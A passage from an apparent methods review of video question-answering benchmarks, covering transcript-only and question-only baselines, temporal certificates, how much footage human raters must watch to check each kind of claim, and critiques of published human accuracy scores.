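Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used longer videos. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* tested a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on the 2,232 Video-MME questions whose videos have subtitles. Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote multiple-choice questions about 61 old feature films for *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) used 53 films averaging 88 minutes and paired each true statement about the story with a slightly altered false one. A model got credit only if it judged both statements correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

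The table also includes the human scores from TVQA for comparison. All figures are percentages. The last column is the minimum share of questions answerable from either source, calculated as above.

| Source | Solver | Question only | Transcript only | Silent video | Both | Either source, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | People | 32.6 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 89.4 | 32 |
| *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* | Qwen3-VL-4B | not tested | 61.6 | 63.1 | 73.1 | 35 |
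| Bamman and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6 | 48.1 | 39.3 | 61.1 | 2 |
| Zaranis and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.4 (with film title and year) | 58.9 | 37.9 | 63.8 | 11 |

On Video-MME, the score with only the transcript was 61.6%, almost as high as with 256 frames and no transcript. Adding subtitles to the frames gained only 10 points, which greatly understates what the text can do alone. Some of the 61.6% must come from the questions' wording, but the question-only score in the same experiment, 30.6%, can't simply be subtracted because it comes from the 468 items without subtitles.

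The results for the Hollywood films were nearly the opposite. Dialogue was again the better single source, but dialogue and images hardly overlapped, and Gemini 3 Flash did much better with the full film and its sound than with either alone. The comparison is slightly uneven because the silent version had only 256 frames, while the version with sound was the full video. But the extra frames probably don't explain much of the difference, since going from 64 to 256 frames never raised any tested model's score by more than 3.6 points.

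Bamman and colleagues also removed questions that models could answer from their training data. Given only a film's title and year, three frontier models had answered 39 to 41% of the original 779 questions correctly, so the researchers dropped 151 to bring this down to about chance. Zaranis and colleagues chose films with few online reviews for the same reason, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 45.4% with only the title and year, more than it scored with the silent film. Its transcript-only score is therefore hard to interpret, because names and plot in the dialogue may be enough for a model to recognise a film and recall the rest.

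The experiment also shows that a small gain from pictures can reflect a weakness in the model. Adding frames from the whole film to the subtitles raised Gemini's score by only 4.9 points. Annotators had marked where the evidence was for some statements about a single scene. On these statements, the model's score rose from 59.4% to 74.0% when it got subtitles and frames from the marked stretch instead of the whole film. The pictures were useful, but the model used them poorly when they were scattered among frames from an hour and a half of film.

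Transcripts do much worse when a question asks for a full explanation. *LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) asked open-ended questions about what film characters know and believe, and used a language model to check each answer against a list of required claims. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and correctness, Qwen3.6 scored 0.165 from subtitles, 0.099 from silent video and 0.304 from both. It scored 0.505 from the screenplay, which also describes actions and settings, but the screenplay had an advantage because the questions and required claims came from it. According to the paper, many answers depend on actions and reactions that the dialogue doesn't describe. The lack of answer options probably matters too, since someone who knows only half the story can often pick the right option but can't write a full explanation.

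*MovieRecapsQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models gave more factual answers with the dialogue alone than with both the dialogue and the pictures. Even on questions classed as visual, removing the pictures raised the average score from 3.15 to 3.88 out of 5. People who had both sources averaged 3.84 on a sample of these questions. It is hard to believe that models without pictures describe what a scene looks like better than people who watched it, and the scoring is a likelier explanation. The language model that judged the answers had the subtitles and a list of facts about the scene, but not the video, so it could easily have found support for answers that stayed close to the dialogue.

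### Sound and step-by-step reasoning in Video-MME-v2

*Video-MME-v2* compares models with and without speech, but has no transcript-only test. Gemini-3-Pro's group score was 49.4 with speech and 38.2 without, and its ordinary accuracy was 66.1% with speech and 56.8% without. Gemini received the original audio, so part of the gain may come from tone or sound effects. GPT-5's group score was 37.0 with speech and 26.4 without. These gains are *t* + *b* in the notation above. Speech helps on about one question in ten, after subtracting any questions it causes the model to get wrong, but these results don't show how many questions could be answered from the transcript alone.

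The benchmark's makers also compared models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Thinking generally helped more when subtitles were available. For Qwen3.5-122B, it raised the group score by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. The makers conclude that models rely too heavily on language when they reason, and that thinking can make them perform worse when no text is available.

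The reported figures support the first half of this claim well, but the second half much less. Without subtitles, Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.6 points, which could be noise. The one large drop was in KimiVL-16B, which lost 3.3 points both with and without subtitles, so missing text can't be the reason. An auditor should still run the transcript tests with thinking switched on, because that is when models benefit most from text.

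### Whether speech counts as evidence

Researchers disagree about whether answering from the transcript is a shortcut. Lei and colleagues treat dialogue as part of the video. They argue that people interact through language, so a system that has to work among people must combine visual information with speech. On this view, muting a lecture makes the task artificial, and a model that answers from the lecturer's words is not taking a shortcut.

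*Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* leaves subtitles out of its main tests because they can hide differences in how well methods use the pictures. On questions about subtitled videos, its method for choosing frames beat a simpler one by 2.2 points without the subtitles, but the advantage disappeared when both methods had them.

Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A transcript-only score of 60% is a serious defect if the benchmark's makers present the total score as a measure of visual understanding, but not if the benchmark is meant to test whether models can answer people's questions about videos.

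Whether speech is enough to support an answer depends on what the answer claims. Speech is the best evidence of what someone said, but it is less reliable evidence of what happened, because speakers make mistakes, joke, lie and talk about things that are off screen. In an example from *LF-VideoQA*, taken from *Deadpool & Wolverine*, Wade promises Logan at minute 35 that an agency can repair Logan's ruined world, but admits at minute 61 that he isn't sure it can. A reader who stopped at the first line would know that Wade made the promise, but not whether the agency could repair Logan's world.

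Inference from speech has a similar weakness. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a woman says "stitch me up", and a reader can reasonably infer that she is bleeding. The pictures show that she is, but the reader was still guessing about something they hadn't seen.

### Claims that a rater can check by searching the transcript

Raters can use the same distinction. Suppose a model, asked about the cooking video from the introduction, writes, "The cook says the rice is scorched and leaves the pot in the sink." This sentence contains two claims, which a rater should check separately.

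The rater can settle the first from the transcript. They search for "scorched", find "I've scorched it, I'll have to start again," and read a few lines on either side to make sure that "it" is the rice. If the transcript doesn't name speakers, or comes from speech recognition, the rater can play those few seconds to check who said it and whether the words are right.

Searching the transcript can't settle the second claim, because nobody mentions the sink. The lack of a mention isn't evidence against it, since people rarely say where they put things. The line about scorching makes the claim plausible, but the cook could just as well have thrown the pot away or left it on the stove, so the rater has to watch the footage after minute 31.

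Claims that something never happened can also be about either the speech or the pictures. A rater can check in seconds that a cook never mentions salt by searching the transcript of an hour of speech, allowing for other wordings and transcription errors. But a transcript without the word "salt" doesn't settle whether the cook *adds* any, because the cook could do so without mentioning it.

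## Deciding how much of a video a rater must watch

A rater has to decide whether an answer is true of one particular video, but from general knowledge they can only predict what usually happens in videos of that kind. Those predictions are correct when the video is typical, which is why the answers to so many benchmark questions can be guessed. Raters are useful for atypical videos, and they have to watch a video to know whether it is one.

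### Guessing and checking

Suppose a model answers the question about the second pot of rice for 100 cooking videos. In 90 of them, the first pot burned. In the other ten, something less common happened, such as a guest knocking the pot over. The model relies on its language prior and answers "the first pot burned" every time, so it makes ten errors.

Suppose a model answers 100 video questions from a prior and gets 90 right. A rater who relies on the same prior and doesn't watch the videos approves all 100 answers. Ninety of these verdicts are right, but the rater catches none of the errors because they make the same mistakes as the model. A program that approved every answer would do just as well without paying a rater. A careless rater who watches every video but gets one verdict in ten wrong also ends up with 90 correct verdicts. This rater catches nine of the ten errors but rejects nine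 correct answers. Because the two raters have the same overall accuracy, telling them apart requires measuring the share of wrong answers each one catches.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces S-MME, a test made up entirely of questions for which the answer a person would expect is wrong. It has 320 questions on videos that average 15 minutes and run up to 107. In 148 questions, the wording makes one particular wrong option look likely. In the other 172, a short, striking clip makes the wrong option look likely, but the rest of the video contradicts it. Annotators marked the footage that settles each question and the wrong option a person would expect. They dropped any question that still had more than one possible answer given the full video.

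The last column of the table is calculated from the other two. All figures are percentages.

| Solver | Correct | Chose the expected wrong option | Share of errors that went to that option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.2 | 3.2 | 36 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.2 | 16.1 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 20.5 | 38 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.5 | 44.0 | 55 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 9.5 | 59.1 | 65 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models often follow a plausible shortcut even when they have the decisive evidence. The two small open models at the bottom clearly favor the expected option, but this is much less clear for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the questions have four options, a model that spread its errors evenly would choose the expected option in a third of them, and these two models choose it only slightly more often. Most of their errors look like ordinary failures to find or understand the evidence.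 Missing evidence probably explains part of the small models' results too, since they received 64 frames, or about one every 14 seconds for a video of average length. When the researchers gave models more frames, accuracy rose, but the share choosing the expected option fell more slowly.

All of these models are old by now, and current ones would probably do better. The set also can't be used to estimate how often the expected answer is wrong in ordinary videos, because it includes only cases where it is wrong. The human row matters most for raters. People got nine in ten of these questions right, so the evidence was in the videos. A rater who skipped the video would have had only the wording to go on, and the researchers chose 148 of the questions because their wording points to a wrong answer.

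### Temporal certificates

Raters who accept that they have to watch a video still need to know how much of it to watch. Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023) proposed a measure of this, the temporal certificate, in *EgoSchema*, their benchmark of three-minute videos from wearable cameras. A temporal certificate is the smallest set of clips that would convince a person of an answer if they saw nothing else of the video. Its length is the total length of those clips.

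Four conventions complete the definition:

- A certificate is at least 0.1 seconds long, because people can't mark shorter moments reliably.
- Two clips less than five seconds apart count as one.
- If a fact needs verifying at several places in the video, the annotator makes a reasonable judgment about how much to include.
- The verifier knows any rule that holds for the whole dataset, which Mangalam and colleagues call a meta-rule.

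The last convention can greatly change the result. Kinetics-400 is a set of short clips, each assigned to exactly one of 400 action classes. A verifier who knows this needs to see only a fraction of a second of skiing to accept the label "skiing". Without the rule, the verifier would have to watch all ten seconds to check that none of the other 399 actions occurs.

Multiple-choice questions add the meta-rule that exactly one option is correct. For the rice item, a rater needs to see only a few seconds of the blackened pot, because only one option mentions burning. Free-text answers have no such rule, so if a model's answer is that the rice burned while the cook was chopping vegetables, the rater also needs to see the chopping. Certificates measured on multiple-choice items therefore tend to underestimate how much video a rater of free-text answers must watch.

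Mangalam and colleagues measured certificates for 100 EgoSchema questions and found a median of about 100 seconds in clips of 180 seconds, more than five times the figure for the next-highest dataset they measured. But annotators had already removed every question with a certificate under 30 seconds, so the estimate describes questions selected for needing a lot of footage. In *Temporal Chain of Thought*, Arnab, Iscen and colleagues (2025) describe EgoSchema as requiring at least 56% of the video, or 100 of 180 seconds, but 100 seconds is the median, so about half of the questions need less.

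Across the datasets that Mangalam and colleagues compared, certificate length was only weakly related to video length. A question about one moment needs the same few seconds of evidence in a long video as in a short one. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the same percentage to an hour of video and ask raters to watch 33 minutes.

The time it takes to find those seconds does grow with the length of the video. Certificate length excludes this search time by design, because Mangalam and colleagues wanted to measure how hard the evidence is to understand separately from how hard it is to find. For the oven question, the certificate is a fraction of a second in which the display is legible. A rater who doesn't know when the fish goes in and starts from the beginning will watch half an hour of video, on average, before reaching that moment, so certificate length is a fair guide to working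 time only for raters who already have the timestamps.

### Timestamps for the scenes a question needs

Some benchmarks now have such timestamps. For *KFS-Bench*, Li, Ishida and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark, to the second, every stretch of video needed to answer 1,291 questions from LongVideoBench and 888 from Video-MME. Stretches that supply the same information count as one scene, and a viewer needs to see enough of only one of them.

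By this count, 1,575 of the 2,179 questions, or 72%, need a single scene. The rest need an average of 2.5 scenes in LongVideoBench and 3.4 in Video-MME. A rater with these timestamps would usually have to open the video at only one place. Real questions may require more viewing, though. Li and colleagues left out Video-MME's summary questions because they found it too hard to set clear standards for marking the evidence. They also dropped questions for which annotators couldn't find the relevant footage.

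Li and colleagues used the same annotations to test how often a model is right without the evidence. They gave InternVL3-8B, a small open model, frames from everywhere except the scenes that each Video-MME question needs, and it answered 53.8% correctly. With frames only from those scenes, and every scene covered, it answered 73.2% correctly. Chance is 25%, so the model kept about 60% of its above-chance accuracy without any frames from the marked scenes. Some of this must come from the wording of the questions, and some may come from hints elsewhere in the video, so a rater can't infer from a correct-looking answer that the model found the right moment.

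People often disagree about exactly when an event in a video starts and ends. In *Dense-Captioning Events in Videos*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2017) had two workers independently describe the events in each of nearly 10,000 short videos and mark when each event began and ended. They measured agreement as the time both workers included divided by the time either included. The average was 70.2%, even after matching each event to the best combination of the other worker's events. Two intervals of equal length score 70% if one starts later than the other by about 18% of that length, or about six seconds for the average event, which lasted 36 seconds. Raters who get clips cut exactly to one person's marks may therefore miss the start or end of what matters. Ten extra seconds on each side would reduce that risk and add little viewing time.

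### People who watched less of EgoSchema

Mangalam and colleagues also tested how well people answer EgoSchema questions under five conditions. Chance accuracy is 20%. The unconstrained condition used 180 clips (nine hours of video), and each of the others used 100 clips (five hours). The last column is a 95% margin of error, calculated here assuming one independent answer per clip.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Clips | Margin (points) |
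|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within one minute | 67.0 | 100 | ±9.2 |
| Answer within three minutes | 68.0 | 100 | ±9.1 |
| Video at one frame per second | 67.2 | 100 | ±9.2 |
| No constraint | 75.0 | 180 | ±6.3 |
| Watch first, then read the question, no rewatching | 76.2 | 100 | ±8.3 |

In the first row, people given one minute, a third of the clip's running time, lost only eight points, which might seem to justify paying for less rating time. Mangalam and colleagues call the one-minute result impressive and suggest that people who watched before reading the question did best because they could concentrate on the video.

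The samples are too small to support either reading. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, from *n*₁ and *n*₂ answers, is

√( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ).

For the one-minute and unconstrained conditions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.67 × 0.33/100 + 0.75 × 0.25/180), or 5.7 points. The 8-point difference has a 95% margin of about 11 points, so the time limit could lower the result by as much as 19 points or not at all. The three-minute and one-frame-per-second results differ from the unconstrained one by 7 and 7.8 points, with the same margin. The advantage of watching first is 1.2 points with a margin of more than 10, so it doesn't need an explanation.

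When pooled, the three restricted conditions average 67.4% over about 300 answers, and the two unrestricted ones average 75.4% over about 280. The difference is again 8 points, but the margin of error shrinks to 7.3 points, so the difference just exceeds sampling error. Restrictions probably reduce people's accuracy somewhat. But this calculation treats all the answers as independent, so the pooled margin is only approximate if the same clips appeared in several conditions. To detect an 8-point difference between two single conditions four times in five, a tester would need about 500 answers in each.

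Viewing limits also shouldn't be set from these numbers because none of the five conditions withheld the video, so they don't show how much of the 67% came from watching. In Piercy and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% on EgoSchema without any video, which suggests that wording alone can help a solver considerably. A person with one minute may skim the clip, form an impression and rely on the options to choose an answer. Although reasonable in a multiple-choice test, this is a poor way to check an answer. The equivalent limit for an hour of video would be 20 minutes, and nobody has shown that the same loss would apply.

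### Raters who see only selected moments

An employer can direct raters to the relevant moments instead of hurrying them through the whole video. The best evidence that this can work is Islam and Song's rating study, in which workers compared answers using clips that a model had selected, at about $4.70 a pair.

Of the workers' 456 ratings, 93.0% favoured the answer that the researchers intended to be better. All three workers agreed on 126 of the 152 pairs, and the majority chose the intended answer on 147. The best AI judge scored 75.4% on the full benchmark, but it had to work from frames drawn from a collection of about 100 hours of video, while the workers' clips came from the two correct segments.

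The result depends on how the clips were chosen. Qwen-3.7-Plus selected them after receiving both half-hour segments in full, the question and the reference answer. It searched for footage to support each sentence of the reference answer, so the workers saw evidence chosen to support that answer. If the competing answer mentioned a red kettle that appears ten minutes later, a worker had no clip of it and would probably have counted it as an invention. The same model had earlier screened the benchmark's questions and answers for quality, so any event it missed then could be missing from the clips too.

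The workers also had to find only errors in visual details. Islam and Song produced the worse answers by having a model alter details such as colours, positions, gestures and objects. They told it not to change statistics or the order of events, and not to use negative statements such as "the video does not show". The 93.0% is therefore good evidence that people can check visual details from selected clips, but it is little evidence that they can check claims about the order of events, how often something happened or whether it happened at all.

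Everyday rating usually has no reference answer, so a person or a search system has to find the relevant clips from the question or the answer under review. Automatic search is still unreliable at this. Islam and Song's best retrieval system ranked both segments containing the evidence in its top ten, out of a few hundred, for 37.9% of questions, and at least one for 79.0%. Searching one hour of video should be easier than searching 100 hours.

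The researchers also examined 100 pairs that the four strongest AI judges got wrong. In about 61 cases, the retrieval system never found the deciding footage. In another 15, it found the right 30 seconds, but none of the frames taken from them showed the deciding moment. In one documentary, for example, the label "spiny dogfish" is on screen at 11:36, but no frame included it, and all four judges relied on an unrelated transcript passage that names a different species. A human rater with the wrong clips could easily make the same mistake.

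Even well-chosen clips hide certain errors from a rater:

- **Events outside the clips.** Clips can't rule out a sixth tasting of the sauce or a pinch of salt.
- **Later changes.** A clip from minute 33 shows the burnt pot in the sink, but not that the cook takes it out and scrubs it at minute 50.
- **Missing context.** For the question "On what floor is the washing machine?", Arnab and colleagues' model found the washing machine, but the selected frames alone made it hard to tell which floor it was on.
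- **Proportion.** Three clips of a cheerful cook could come from an evening that was mostly bad-tempered.

Arnab and colleagues addressed the washing machine case by adding a small number of frames spread evenly over the whole video. Raters would benefit from the same thing, such as a strip of one still per minute, which takes little time to scan. Selecting clips separately for every claim in every answer under comparison also helps, so that the clips cover both answers fairly.

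An employer can estimate what raters miss by watching only part of a video by having a second group watch the full video for a random sample of answers and counting how many verdicts change. If none of 60 verdicts changed, the true rate of change would be below about 5%, with 95% confidence. The sample should include counts and claims of absence in the same proportion as real answers do, or the result will have the same blind spot as Islam and Song's.

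### The viewing that each kind of claim needs

An answer usually contains several claims, and the logical form of each claim determines how much footage a rater must watch to check it. The table covers claims about what appears on screen, with examples from the cooking video. A rater can check claims about speech by searching the transcript.

| Claim | Example | To confirm it | To refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
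| Something occurs | The cook uses butter. | One clip that shows it | Every stretch in which it could have happened |
| Order | The fish goes into the oven after the second pot goes on the stove. | One clip of each event, with its time | The same two clips |
| Count | The cook tastes the sauce five times. | The whole video | Six clips if the true number is higher, the whole video if it is lower |
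| Absence | The cook never adds salt. | The whole video | One clip |
| Summary | The cook stays cheerful for most of the evening. | The whole video, or an even sample if a rough verdict will do | Clips that together cover at least half the evening |

False occurrence claims take longer to check than true ones. A rater checking whether butter appears in a video can stop on seeing it, but has to watch to the end if it never appears. Raters under time pressure will be tempted to stop early and approve the claim, assuming that the butter is probably there even though they haven't seen it. Instructions should tell raters what to do in that situation.

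Some claims about the order of events also imply that something didn't happen earlier. Suppose a rater is checking "The rice goes on before the cook starts chopping", and has one clip of the rice going on at minute 12 and another of the cook chopping at minute 15. The rater must also watch the first 12 minutes, because the cook might have chopped an onion at minute 5. Words such as "first", "only", "until" and "again" are a sign that the rater needs to see more than the events themselves.

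Causal claims are even harder to check. To accept that the rice burned because the cook was busy chopping, a rater needs to see the chopping and then the smoke, and needs some reason to think nothing else was responsible. If the cook turned up the heat at minute 20, the explanation is at best incomplete. Raters can rarely prove a cause from footage, so it is more realistic to ask them whether the video supports the explanation and whether anything between the two events contradicts it.

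A rater often doesn't need to watch the whole video. To check the claim that the cook never adds salt *to the sauce*, the rater only needs to watch the part in which the sauce is on the stove. If a fixed camera shows a closed oven for ten minutes, the rater can play that footage very fast. The rater should write down what they skipped and why, because any error would be in the skipped part.

Arnab and colleagues' results on LVBench follow the same pattern. In their system, a model selects the frames it needs before it answers. The model selected fewer than 10% of the frames for questions about specific moments, and the largest share for summaries. These proportions were consistent with the time ranges that human annotators had marked for the same question types.

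### Rater minutes for a ten-claim answer

The cost of all this is easiest to see in an example. Suppose that a model describes the one-hour cooking video in an answer with ten claims, and that a rater must give a verdict on each. The example rests on these assumed figures:

- The rater watches 30 seconds of video for each event, the length of the clips in Islam and Song's study.
- Each verdict takes 30 seconds to decide and record.
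- Searching the transcript for one remark, including the verdict, takes one minute.
- The fish goes into the oven at minute 50.

| Claim | Kind | Minutes with timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| The cook puts rice on the stove. | Occurrence | 1.0 |
| The cook chops vegetables with their back to the stove. | Occurrence | 1.0 |
| Smoke rises from the pot. | Occurrence | 1.0 |
| The cook says that the rice is scorched. | Speech | 1.0 |
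| The cook puts the burnt pot in the sink. | Occurrence | 1.0 |
| The cook is chopping before the smoke appears. | Order, same clips as above | 0.5 |
| The fish goes in after the second pot goes on. | Order, two new clips | 1.5 |
| The cook tastes the sauce five times. | Count | Whole video |
| The cook never adds salt. | Absence | Whole video |
| The cook stays cheerful for most of the evening. | Summary | Whole video |

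Checking the first seven claims takes seven minutes. Checking any one of the last three takes an hour, but the rater can check all three in a single viewing. That viewing also shows everything needed for the first seven, so the timestamps no longer save any time. The next table compares four ways of working, with pay calculated for one rater at $8.23 an hour, the average in Islam and Song's study.

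| Task | Watching (minutes) | Searching and verdicts (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seven claims, with timestamps | 3 | 4 | 7 | $0.96 |
| First seven claims, without timestamps | 50 | 3.5 | 53.5 | $7.34 |
| All ten claims, normal speed | 60 | 5 | 65 | $8.92 |
| All ten claims, double speed | 30 | 5 | 35 | $4.80 |

The 35 minutes in the last row is probably too optimistic. Krishna and colleagues played videos at double speed by default and let workers change it. Workers chose a mean speed of 1.91 times normal, but the median was normal speed, so most people slowed the video down. Brief actions such as tasting a sauce are also easier to miss at double speed.

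Even 65 minutes leaves no time for pausing or rewinding. Krishna and colleagues had workers write a paragraph about each video and mark the time of every event, which took a median of 1.46 times the video's length and a mean of 2.88 times. At those rates, an hour of video would take 88 minutes (median) or 173 minutes (mean). Giving ten verdicts is less work than writing and timing a description, so a careful rater would probably need between 65 and 88 minutes.

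An employer who can't afford a full viewing for every answer has several options. If the only question is whether the answer is entirely correct, raters should start with the claims that are quickest to check and stop at the first error. If two answers in five contain an error among the first seven claims (another assumed figure), the average time falls from 65 minutes to at most 44, because only the other three in five need a full viewing.

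When three people rate each answer, one can watch the whole video while the other two check the seven local claims from clips. This takes 79 minutes in total instead of 195. But only the rater who watched the whole video can then judge the count, the absence and the summary, so there is no second judgment to compare with theirs.

Timestamps are worth making if raters will see several answers about the same video. A timed description of the hour would take 88 minutes to write at the median rate of Krishna and colleagues' workers. It would save 46.5 minutes on the local claims of each answer, so the total time saved would exceed the writing time by the second answer, or by the fourth at the mean rate. The description won't include everything, because workers wrote only about one extra sentence for each extra minute of video, which would give roughly 60 entries for the hour. Those entries would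 surely include the smoke but might omit the third tasting of the sauce.

Finally, raters need a verdict for claims they couldn't check. If the only choices are "correct" and "incorrect", a rater who has watched seven minutes of clips must guess about anything the clips don't show. The rater will probably mark a plausible claim correct, which repeats the model's answer without checking it. A third option, "not checked", is easy to add, and the employer can count the claims marked that way to see how much of the answer nobody has verified.

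## Measuring human accuracy and checking published human scores

Human accuracy on video questions depends heavily on the rules people answer under. *MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five people on 120 questions about specialist videos. They scored 49.7% from memory, 86.8% when they could look things up, and 95.3% after revising their wrong answers. The people, questions and videos were the same throughout, so a single "human score" for such a benchmark means little without the rules that produced it.

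### Five published baselines

Anyone who runs a human baseline has to decide who answers, what they see and hear, whether they can rewatch the video or look things up, how long they get, how many questions they answer, and whether a separate group will answer without the video. Few researchers arrange such a group.

Four other human baselines differ in whom they tested and how. *Video-MME-v2* scored the reviewers who had checked its questions. *Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested students on educational videos and asked some questions both before and after viewing. *VideoMemBench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed people only the still frames that models receive. Zaranis and colleagues had people watch whole films and then answer from memory.

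The table gives plain accuracy in percent. The last column shows the best model in the same paper, and most of these models are now old.

| Benchmark | Who answered | What they had | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME-v2 | Reviewers of the questions | Full video with sound | 94.9 | 66.1 |
| MMVU | Three graduate students and two authors | Silent video, then also books and the internet | 49.7, 86.8, 95.3 | 77.0 |
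| Video-MMMU | Senior undergraduates | Full video and course notes, no internet | 74.4 | 65.8 |
| VideoMemBench | Twenty annotators, two per dialogue | 128 frames | 88.1 | 52.3 |
| Zaranis and colleagues' films | 24 annotators, one per film | Full film, optional subtitles, no rewatching | 90.5 | 79.8 |

In the table, people outscore the best model on four of the five benchmarks. On MMVU, people scored 27 points below the best model in the stage where they couldn't look anything up, and 10 points above it in the stage where they could.

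### People who helped to make the questions

The 94.9% human score for Video-MME-v2 comes from people who knew the questions well. Fifty reviewers, none of whom had written the questions, checked them in several rounds, with at least two reviewers per video. They then confirmed the revisions with the writers and answered the whole set themselves.

This is a good way to find bad questions but a poor way to estimate how new viewers would score. If a reviewer understood a question differently from its writer, the team had a reason to change the question or the key, so the reviewers' final score partly measures their agreement with a key they helped settle. New viewers would probably score lower, though the paper doesn't show by how much. The paper also calls one of its checks "independent blind testing", meaning that the testers hadn't written the questions. The testers had the video, so this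 check doesn't show whether the questions can be answered without it.

Two of the five people in MMVU's baseline were among the benchmark's authors, and authors had also helped validate its questions. This may have raised the group's second-stage score of 86.8%, but even if both authors had answered every question correctly, the other three would have averaged 78%.

The paper first gives the number of participants as five and later as four, but its percentages show that there were five. Each participant answered 30 questions in each of four disciplines, so five people gave 150 answers per discipline. The reported 54.7% for science is 82 out of 150. Four people would have given 120 answers, and no whole number out of 120 rounds to 54.7%. The same test works on many published scores, and it sometimes shows that a percentage is based on far fewer answers than the text suggests.

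The three "experts" were graduate students specialising in biology, anaesthesiology and East Asian literature, but each answered questions from science, healthcare, the humanities and engineering, so most questions were outside their own field. Specialists answering only within their field would probably have needed to look up much less, so the 49.7% shouldn't be read as the accuracy of experts working from memory.

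### Full video or the model's frames

Hu and colleagues' VideoMemBench has a series of questions about each video, and many refer to earlier questions or answers. Models receive 128 frames spread over the whole video. The human annotators saw the same frames and timestamps, not the full video, and could reread the earlier questions and their own answers. They answered 88.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 52.3% for Claude Opus 5, the best model tested.

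If the people had watched the full videos, some of that 36-point gap could have come from events that fell between the models' frames. Giving people and models the same frames rules this out, so the gap shows that the models use the frames and the conversation less well than people do.

However, the 88.1% is surprisingly high. In a one-hour video, 128 frames are 28 seconds apart, and in the longest video, at more than 23 hours, they are 11 minutes apart. The model that wrote the questions saw frames much closer together from the relevant stretch, so some of the deciding details should be missing from the 128. Most of the questions may be about things that stay on screen for a long time, or people may have inferred what the frames didn't show. Some annotators may also have recognised a dialogue they had reviewed earlier, since the researchers avoided this only "where possible". Separate human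 scores for short and very long videos would help distinguish these explanations.

A frames-only baseline would be much less suitable for brief events. *Moment-Video* timed 609 events that decided the answers to a sample of its questions, and 87.7% lasted a second or less. With one frame every 28 seconds, the annotator would never see most such events, so a low human score would reflect the sampling rather than human ability. To address this in its analysis of models, *Moment-Video* had people judge whether the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer. Models still made many errors when the frames were judged sufficient.

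A full-video baseline estimates how far a system is from a person who watches the whole video, including whatever the system loses by sampling frames, while a frames-only baseline estimates how well the model uses the frames it receives. Both are worth having, but benchmark developers who can collect only one should choose according to the claim they intend to make.

The Video-MME-v2 reviewers heard the original audio, so a fair comparison uses models' scores with sound or subtitles. The benchmark also reports model scores on silent frames, where Gemini-3-Pro falls to 56.8%, but there is no human score for silent video. Comparing the human score of 94.9% with 56.8% would overstate the gap by about nine points.

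### Knowledge from outside the video

Both MMVU and Video-MMMU show how much of a human score can come from sources other than the video.

In MMVU's first stage, participants had three and a half hours to answer the 120 questions without reference material. In the second, they had four more hours to review answers they were unsure of, using textbooks and the internet, but they weren't told which answers were wrong. In the third, they revised each incorrect answer using the background knowledge that the question writers had listed. Because participants knew which answers to change in this last stage, the final figure of 95.3% is better read as a check that the questions can be answered than as a human test score in the usual sense.

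Zhao and colleagues compare models with human accuracy in the second stage, when participants could look things up. GPT-4o's 66.7% is 20 points below that score but 17 points above the first-stage score. Either comparison is defensible. The first stage seems the fairer match for a model without a search tool, since participants had no books either, but the model was also trained on a great many textbooks, and specialists normally look things up at work. Looking things up raised human accuracy by 37 points with no change in the video. Much of the participants' difficulty was therefore a lack of knowledge, so the benchmark's human score is a poor guide to how well people understand what they see.

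Each of the 300 videos in Video-MMMU has one question that asks students to apply the lesson to a new problem, usually one from a college exam. The students tried this question before watching the video and again afterwards. Hu and colleagues report that 72 answers went from wrong to right (40.4% of those wrong at first) and 13 went from right to wrong (10.7% of those right at first). It follows that 178 answers were wrong and 122 were right before viewing, so the students scored about 41% before the video and 60.3% after it.

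The students' first attempt, made before watching the video, is close to a human blind test, but it covers only one of the three questions per video. A blind score would be most informative for the other two, which ask what the video shows and explains, but students answered those only after watching. The first attempt also wasn't strictly blind, since the question came with its own image and students could use their course notes.

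The same calculation for models gives much smaller gains, about 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 20 for the students. Before viewing, the models scored about 48% and 51%, both higher than the students. After viewing, the students led both models by less than five points, so the final scores alone don't show how much more the students improved. Some of their gain may come from having a second try at a familiar problem, or from knowing what to look for while they watched. A control group that got a second try without the video would show how much the second try alone contributes.

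### Memory, rewatching and time

In Zaranis and colleagues' film study, people judged 90.5% of the statements correctly, although they couldn't rewatch or take notes. Models had an advantage because their frames and subtitles remained available while they answered. However, the writers had been asked for statements about events that viewers remember, and the researchers had removed 104 pairs of statements after people complained that they were ambiguous, badly worded or about trivial details. The result is good evidence that people remember the main events of a film, but it is no reason to expect the same accuracy for details such as the colour of a coat or the number of times a door opens.

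Answering from memory suits a study of what people take away from a film. It is less suitable for estimating the best people can do, because a wrong answer may mean only that the person forgot. To estimate people's best performance, a study should let them see the question, rewatch whatever they like and take as long as they need.

Time limits are worth reporting even when they seem generous. MMVU's first stage allowed 1 minute 45 seconds per question, enough to watch an average video (51 seconds) once and think for about a minute. MMVU's validators took over four minutes to check a question. The time-limited tests of EgoSchema had too few answers to measure the effect of a limit precisely, but a human score produced under a time limit should at least come with the median time people used.

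### Scoring rules that widen the gap

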